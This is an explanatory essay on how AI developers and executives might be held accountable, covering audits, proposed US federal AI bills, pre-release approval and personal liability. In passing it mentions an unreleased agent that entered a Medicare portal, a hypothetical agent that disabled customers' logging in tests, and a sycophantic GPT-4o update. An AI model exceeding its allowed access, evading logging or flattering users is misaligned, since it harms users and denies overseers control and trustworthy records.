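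A second settlement, in 2019, addressed some of the reasons an assessor might miss such a problem. Facebook paid $5 billion and agreed to a new order that requires the assessor to gather and test evidence independently, without relying mainly on managers' assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor.

In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook's parent, Meta, of breaking the order, citing gaps that the new assessor had found. It proposed that Meta launch no new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material weaknesses. This would have come close to giving an outside reviewer the right to block releases, and Meta went to court to resist it.

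The agency's independence is now much weaker. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A president who favours or resents an AI company can now replace the commissioners investigating it. Caputo also discusses *Jarkesy*, a 2024 ruling that took away agencies' power to decide civil penalty cases in-house. Any new federal AI regulator that wanted to fine a developer would probably have to persuade a court, and perhaps a jury, which is slower but gives the developer a fairer hearing.

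### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, the New York City law on hiring software, has been in force since July 2023. Employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants of its use. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation.

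In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. About 95% of the employers had posted no audit report, but an outsider couldn't tell how many of them were breaking the law. An employer without a posted report might use no such tool, might use one that the law didn't cover, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

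The trouble came from how the city defined a covered tool. Its rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer decides for itself whether the rules apply and doesn't have to tell anybody what it decided. An employer could therefore avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters treated the score as one factor among several, even if nobody had examined their judgement and they interviewed the top-scoring candidates every time.

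Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, the common rule-of-thumb threshold. This may be because most hiring tools are fair, or because employers tend to publish only good results. An employer that gets a bad result has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply after all, since publishing the result would help rejected applicants sue.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department mostly waited for complaints and received two in the first two years of enforcement. Few applicants know that software has scored them, so few would think to complain. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, but the auditors reviewed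 the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

A simple fix would be for the city to require each employer that uses such a tool to file a signed statement of why the law doesn't apply, and to check a random sample. The frontier laws are harder to escape because they cover companies based on computing power and revenue. But they still leave developers similar discretion. For example, a developer must publish a risk summary for a "substantially modified" model, but its own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it could easily have concluded that no summary was required.

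### Bills before Congress

The June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, comes closer than any state law to ensuring that a finding leads to action. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license *independent verification organisations*, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. These auditors would check compliance, as in Illinois, and would also assess whether the company's framework and governance practices were good enough.

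Under the draft, the auditor sends CAISI the report, with any corrective actions it recommends. Within 30 days, the developer has to say what it has done or will do, and attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether that is adequate. Two weeks later, the developer tells the auditor what it has carried out. CAISI can order an extra audit to check the repairs. It can also refer matters to the US attorney general, who can seek an injunction or up to $1 million for each day that a violation continues.

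The auditing section still sets no penalty for ignoring a recommendation. The developer must describe the actions it has taken, "if any", and the penalties are for failing to hire an auditor, give access, file an honest report or keep records. CAISI could, however, write regulations that make some corrections compulsory. If a company gives CAISI information, another clause forbids any government to use it to regulate the company's related activity. A developer's lawyers would surely argue that this covers audit evidence, so Congress should clarify the clause.

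The draft's most disputed clause would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought this clause made it worse than nothing as written. His objection was strong because the draft's own safety rules would also have expired after three years. Audits would have started a year after enactment, leaving time for only four or five audits.

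On 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, the sponsors introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes this as fast for Congress. In a press release from Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, says that setting perfect, permanent rules won't work and calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve their methods, but developers might also shop for a lenient verifier. Under the June draft, CAISI would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. But catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years.

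*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in their other requirements.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
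| FRONTIER Act (revised), Lori Trahan | Builds on the bipartisan House draft | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Depends on a regulator able to judge each model in time |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

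The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has admitted, except that a company couldn't send them away. They would also make Dario Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors much more accurate. But in 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision for its president and found that staff had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between AI companies and having them report to a superior who works elsewhere would help prevent the same problem.

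The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This would go well beyond reviewing how a company made its most important strategic decision, because officials would have a say in the decision itself. The draft has one Republican backer so far. None of the three is law, and the only current federal arrangement specifically for frontier developers is the voluntary White House accord.

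### Approval before release, or penalties afterwards

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful AI models, before political opinion moved towards published safety frameworks. The MONITOR Act would revive something like licensing.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell compared penalties and lawsuits after the event with rules set beforehand. Penalties and lawsuits work better when companies understand the risk better than officials do, and they are cheaper to run because the state acts only when something goes wrong. Rules work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or might never be sued for it.

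Frontier AI meets both conditions. Developers know their models far better than any regulator does, but the worst outcomes would exceed what they could pay. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a delay costing $100 million would remove the danger. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. But a company with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $50 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so on purely financial grounds the company would launch. If the only consequence it faces is a state penalty of $1 million, its expected cost is $1,000.

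This is a strong argument for requiring approval where the harm could be catastrophic, but not for requiring it everywhere. A sycophantic chatbot can do real damage, but a company can withdraw it in a day and pay compensation. For most decisions of that kind, penalties afterwards should be enough if they are much larger than $1 million.

Requiring approval before public release would also miss decisions about internal use. OpenAI had not released the agent that entered the Medicare portal. An approval law would have to cover powerful models from the moment staff give them internet access, or developers could still run their most dangerous systems internally without approval. Evaluators inside a company have an advantage because they can see which systems it is running before it announces them.

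The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an approval requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. An understaffed regulator would have to choose between approving models it hadn't properly examined and delaying good ones, and companies would press hard for approval.

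Critics of approval reasonably fear that officials would replace expert judgement with their own. One question in the June draft, for instance, is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about the answer. Officials also have an incentive to delay models, because approving one that causes a disaster could end their careers, while few people would notice the good that a delayed model might have done.

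But the developer's experts aren't neutral either. They work for a company that gains from launching, while people outside it bear much of the risk. A regulator can check their judgement without redoing all of it. Caputo notes that when American courts review the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct. An AI regulator could similarly refuse approval when a promised test is missing, when nobody answered a serious objection or when the company's risk estimate falls outside any reasonable range, and otherwise let the company decide.

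The other objection is that regulators would end up rewarding paperwork. Caputo argues that American law increasingly checked procedure instead of substance because judges and legislators couldn't understand expert decisions. The result was delay, cost and what Caputo calls "defensive documentation". For example, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble where the law calls for a concise statement.

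A process like that couldn't work for companies that release a major model every few months. It would also favour the developer with the most lawyers over the one with the safest model. A regulator can limit these problems by asking for the file that executives used to make their decision and refusing a longer one written for the regulator. It can then test a few claims, as New York State's auditors did with the 32 companies, and publish how often a company's file was wrong.

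## Personal liability of executives and directors

The penalties in the California, New York and Illinois laws fall on the developer, so an executive who approves a reckless release may lose almost nothing. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and by the time a regulator imposes it, the executive may have collected a bonus for the launch and moved to another company.

Suppose an executive will get a $500,000 bonus for launching a model by December. The launch carries a 5% chance of a $200 million fine, an expected cost to the company of $10 million. If the executive owns 0.1% of the shares, their share of that cost is only $10,000, so they will launch if they consider only money. A rule that took back the bonus after a fine would add an expected cost of $25,000, still far less than the bonus. If a fine also led to an industry ban that cost them $10 million in future pay, that would add another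 $500,000 in expected cost, and launching would no longer be worth it. Real executives also care about their reputations and about not hurting people, but a small personal penalty may change very little.

There is decent evidence that people take fewer risks when their own wealth is at stake. In nineteenth-century New England, new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the laws passed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, compares bankers who married before the laws with those who married after. Banks whose managers had the new protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

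### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because so many people had contributed to each decision. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to most financial firms, is meant to establish in advance who is responsible if something goes wrong.

A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior role. It also submits a *statement of responsibilities*, which lists what that person will answer for, and keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. The bank itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

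If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the senior manager responsible for that part of the business. The regulator has to prove that the bank broke the rule, that the manager was responsible for the area, and that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. In 2013 Parliament passed a harsher version that would have required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that version in 2016. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their area complies with regulation. In either case, a manager with a good record of what they asked and were told is much easier to defend.

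The regime's effect on behaviour is harder to judge. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, surveyed firms for a 2020 evaluation, and about 95% said the regime had improved individual conduct. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that the other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. Public penalties have been much rarer than investigations.

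The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes removing the certification rules and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute, and letting regulators write their own. Firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, though those managers would have the same duties as the rest. The bill was before the House of Lords in July, when Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported that people expected it to become law by the end of the year. Cutting the annual certificates probably won't do much harm, since several firms told the Treasury that the certificates had become a formality. Losing the statements would be much worse, because a regulator would again have to work out after a failure who had been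 in charge.

These accountability rules are not specific to AI. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA for practical guidance on how they apply to firms' use of AI, according to Linklaters. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July, left the regime unchanged, but A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

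### TSB and Carlos Abarca

The best illustration of "reasonable steps" comes from an IT project that didn't involve AI. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its systems to a new platform. The data moved successfully, but online, telephone and branch services failed almost at once. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them all.

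SABIS, an IT subsidiary of TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, built and ran the platform with the help of 85 other suppliers. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had previously run. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620, after a discount for settling. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* describes this as the regulator's first action for a breach of the senior managers' conduct rules.

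The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) criticises four judgements in particular.

| Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Relying on SABIS's letter of 5 April, which expressed confidence that the platform would be ready | The letter cited assurances from three of the four suppliers SABIS considered critical, which SABIS had requested only the day before. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had questioned them |
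| Not asking for an update | Nearly all the assurances mentioned unfinished tests or tasks. Abarca never asked for a new letter before the final decision on 18 April |
| Vouching for SABIS to the board | He gave it one paragraph, ending "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon". The board's papers didn't include the letter |
| Not having SABIS formally reassessed | In October 2017 a report that Abarca helped write had found faults and slow repairs in services already running on the platform |

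The PRA found that Abarca's conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. That is a sensible test for a decision with no single right answer. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, or claim that a better letter would have prevented the failure. Most of the evidence for its finding existed before the migration. An auditor could have compared the letter with Abarca's paragraph on 17 April and reached much the same conclusion.

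But the PRA would almost certainly not have examined the letter if the migration had gone well, and it considered the scale of the disruption when it set the fine. In Abarca's favour, he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he had always intended to wait until the bank was ready.

The fine was set at 15% of his relevant annual income of about £777,000. After the discount, it came to roughly 38 days' pay. Being named in a public notice probably hurt him more. The PRA had fined the bank £18.9 million four months earlier.

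An executive who buys an AI system because of its developer's safety report could easily make the same mistake. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks that, in the absence of specific guidance, past cases on IT migrations partly show what "reasonable steps" means for AI. After Abarca's case, an executive should at least find out which tests the developer has finished, who checked the results, and whether anything has changed since the report. They should also give the board the report itself or an honest account of its gaps.

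### The business judgement rule and the Caremark duty

American courts are much more reluctant to judge business decisions. Many large American companies, including OpenAI's main business and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so its judges often decide what directors owe their shareholders.

Under the *business judgement rule*, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. Shareholders who can't rebut this presumption lose, however badly the decision turned out. Most large companies also have a clause that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Shareholders therefore usually have to show disloyalty or bad faith.

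Directors can sometimes be held personally liable for failures of oversight. Under the *Caremark duty*, named after a 1996 case, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed of serious legal and safety problems, and must then monitor the information it provides. A director who knowingly does neither has acted in bad faith.

The board of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream company, is the clearest example of one with no such system. As Strine (2019) recounts in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the company had ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2014. Managers knew, but the minutes of that year's board meetings don't mention it. In 2015 three people died in an outbreak linked to its products. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed because Blue Bell made only ice cream but, according to the complaint, its board had no committee, regular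 discussion or reporting procedure for food safety. Managers did report on "operational issues", but JD Supra explains that they could choose whether to include food safety, and the court thought this was not enough for something so critical to the business.

Boeing's directors have faced the same kind of claim twice, before the same judge, with opposite results. The first claim followed two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let the claim against the directors proceed. No board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and a former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" it. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing created a board safety committee.

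Then in January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, apparently because of poor manufacturing. Shareholders sued again. By this time the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports the board had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts and other problems, and argued that nearly all of them were warnings the board had ignored. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in August in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Directors would have little reason to ask for thorough reports if a court treated the reports as evidence of disloyalty.

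Courts prefer to ask whether a reporting system existed because minutes and committee charters can show this, and judges can read them without knowing how aircraft are built. To decide whether Boeing should have slowed production, a judge would have to weigh delays against risks while already knowing about the accident.

Shareholders also benefit when directors take sensible risks. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of making $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $2 billion. The expected gain is $700 million, so shareholders with other investments would want it to go ahead. But a director who gets the same fee either way and might be sued over the loss would be safer voting against it.

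Zurn therefore distinguished business risk, where directors have wide discretion, from the risk of breaking the law, where they have none. Many of the warnings about Boeing's workforce and suppliers concerned business risk. Others were too loosely connected to the accident or gave no clear sign of a violation that required the board to act.

The result is fair to Boeing's directors, but it also shows how little the duty requires. Directors can receive excellent reports, make a poor choice in good faith and owe no damages. The Caremark duty helps ensure that warnings reach the board, but it does much less to improve how directors respond to them.

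### Oversight claims about AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim over AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The earlier cases still give some idea of how a court might decide one.

| What the AI company's board did | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Set up no way of hearing about dangerous test results, and never discussed them | Blue Bell | A strong claim, especially if the company does little besides build models |
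| Heard that an agent had disabled customers' logging in three of 200 tests, questioned the staff, and approved the launch | Boeing's second case | The claim almost certainly fails |
| Learned that staff kept skipping a review promised in the company's safety framework, and did nothing | A warning of legal violations | A much better claim, because California requires large developers to follow their frameworks |

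The third example suggests that the new state laws could matter more than their penalties alone would indicate. They require a company to follow its own published promises, which turns some decisions from business risks into legal ones. That gives developers another reason to keep those promises vague. Shareholders would also have to show that the company suffered harm connected with the warning, and a $1 million penalty would do little harm to a large developer.

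AI may also make it harder for directors to show that they were paying attention. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) argues that the legal standard stays the same but the evidence of good faith changes, because algorithms increasingly determine which risks anyone sees. If software reduces 4,000 incident reports to a list of 20 for the board, the directors should have somebody check a sample of the other 3,980, because the software may miss a kind of incident it wasn't designed to notice.

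Oversight suits can be expensive even when they end without a judgment. In July 2025, an $8 billion oversight claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, which Columbia Law School describes as perhaps the first such trial involving a public company director. The shareholders alleged that the defendants had let Facebook violate its 2012 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The parties settled on the second day for an amount later revealed to be $190 million, so the judge never ruled on how the board had handled warnings.

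Only shareholders can bring these claims, and any money goes to the company, not to people harmed by a chatbot or a hacked server.

### Executive certification

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which reformed American auditing, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's financial reports. They must state that, as far as they know, each report contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years.

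A signature makes it harder to claim that the accounts were somebody else's job, but prosecutors still have to prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive they tried under this part of the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

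Evidence on whether certification changed behaviour is mixed. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007) that investors barely reacted, which suggests that they learned little from the certifications.

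Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared companies' accounts before and after the Act in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). After it, managers relied less on accounting choices to raise reported profits and more on real decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. It is unknown how much of this shift was due to certification, because the Act changed many other rules at once. The shift still suggests that if executives have to certify AI test results, some will look for ways to improve the results without making the model safer.

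Executives also protect themselves by making their subordinates sign certificates of their own. This can uncover problems, but it can also produce a chain of reassurances like the one that failed at TSB, where suppliers reassured SABIS, SABIS reassured Abarca, and Abarca reassured the board.

### Clawback and disqualification

A *clawback* is a rule for recovering pay that an executive has already received. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover bonuses from executives if corrected accounts show that the bonuses were too high. This applies even if the executive wasn't at fault, and the company can't reimburse them.

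Clawbacks can have side effects similar to those of certification. In a 2015 paper, Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu found that managers at companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks relied less on accounting choices to improve reported profits and more on changes to the business itself.

*Disqualification* bars someone from holding certain jobs. At the American bank Wells Fargo, the chief executive faced both penalties. Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees, most of them junior. After a public outcry, its board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of chief executive John Stumpf's pay, and in 2020 a regulator fined him $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. The penalty was large enough for other chief executives to notice, although it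 came more than three years after he resigned.

Regulators can also impose a milder order than a ban. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after the company exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. If Rellas later runs another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has a proper security programme. An order like this would suit an AI executive who repeatedly ignored warnings, because leaving the company wouldn't end the obligation.

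### How AI laws could use these tools

An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required AI developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the perjury clause that August, and the governor vetoed the bill the next month. Its successor, SB 53, makes companies liable for false statements but does not require any individual to certify compliance.

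New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the new RAISE Act office, already has a useful model in its cybersecurity rules. The rules require a firm's most senior executive and its security chief to sign a statement each year, either certifying that the firm complied in all important respects or admitting that it didn't and explaining how it will fix the problem. Because the signers can admit noncompliance, it is more reasonable to punish them for a false certification.

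Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 takes a narrower approach. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an online company to name a senior manager responsible for the company's response to an information request. That manager can face criminal charges for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a false answer. AI regulators could easily copy this approach, because a court can punish someone for obstructing a review without having to decide whether a release was wise.

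A certificate for an AI release should state facts that the executive can check, because lawyers are likely to word a broad claim such as "This model is safe" so that it means nothing. The executive should instead certify that they have read a particular test report, that the attached list contains every unresolved objection, and that the company has met each launch condition. Abarca could not truthfully have signed a statement that SABIS's tests were complete on 5 April, so a certificate like this might have prompted him to ask for another letter.

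Choosing a trigger for clawback is harder. Corrected accounts are a fairly clear sign that a bonus was too high, but AI deployment has no equivalent sign. Taking back pay whenever a company withdraws a model would be a serious mistake. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, and executives with bonuses at stake might have argued for keeping it. A board could instead recover pay when an executive concealed test results, ignored a launch condition or misled a reviewer.

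### Objections and possible remedies

A company or regulator may scapegoat whoever is easiest to blame. Abarca was the only person regulators fined over TSB's migration, although the board had approved it, executives shared responsibility for it, and consultants had written more than 40 reports on it. His statement of responsibilities justified examining him, but the others were worth examining too.

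A regulator can reduce this problem by asking who set the deadline and the budget, and whether the person named could have stopped the project. Whoever signs for an AI release should be able to refuse it. Chief executives should also have to answer for making someone responsible without giving that person enough staff or authority. Delaware law moved slightly in this direction in 2023, when a judge ruled that senior officers, as well as directors, owe a duty of oversight. For most officers, that duty covers their own part of the company.

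An executive who is personally liable for a harmful launch but never for a needless delay will delay too much. Liability may also lead good people to turn the job down. After India increased the personal liability of independent directors in 2013, companies found it harder to keep them, as S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Meisner Nielsen found in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (2021). At an AI company, the most careful candidates might be the first to refuse.

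The best protection is to punish people for failing to take reasonable steps, not for causing harm as such. An executive who read the test results, answered the objections and accepted a defensible risk should not be punished if the model later causes an accident. The penalty is also meant to make executives somewhat more cautious. In the New England study, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found that protecting bankers' wealth made their banks riskier, but found no sign that it increased local investment.

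Personal liability may discourage employees from keeping candid records. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, after Russian hackers breached the company. The complaint quoted employees' internal messages about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025, but by then security staff elsewhere had seen that their own messages could be used in a lawsuit.

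Courts can also make it risky to leave things unrecorded. Shareholders in the first Boeing case had obtained more than 44,000 internal documents before they sued. In the 2021 decision, Zurn reasoned that if those documents didn't include evidence helpful to the directors, it was fair to infer that no such evidence existed. British managers likewise need records to show that they took reasonable steps, but they risk keeping far too many. The memorandum recommending TSB's migration was 972 pages long but didn't include the letter from SABIS.

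Since 2025, Delaware law has let most shareholders obtain only formal material such as minutes and board papers, so they may never see a warning that reached executives but not the board. Regulators should keep access to such warnings but make clear that they won't penalise employees for writing them, because companies need engineers to say when a system isn't ready.

Companies usually buy insurance that covers their directors' legal costs and settlements. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement in Boeing's first case. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 American cases over 25 years in which outside directors of public companies, meaning those who weren't also executives, had paid anything themselves. The size of a settlement is therefore a poor guide to what any director lost, though directors can still suffer from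 the time, worry and publicity a case involves.

Removing insurance altogether would drive many sensible people off boards, since even an innocent director can face enormous legal bills. It makes more sense to let insurers pay for a defence but not for a penalty. The FCA already forbids financial firms from paying an employee's fine or insuring the employee against it. The American clawback rule is similar, although a company could raise an executive's salary to make up for the risk. A ban from senior roles is harder to pass on, but it can end a career, so regulators should reserve it for executives who lie to reviewers or repeatedly disregard serious warnings.
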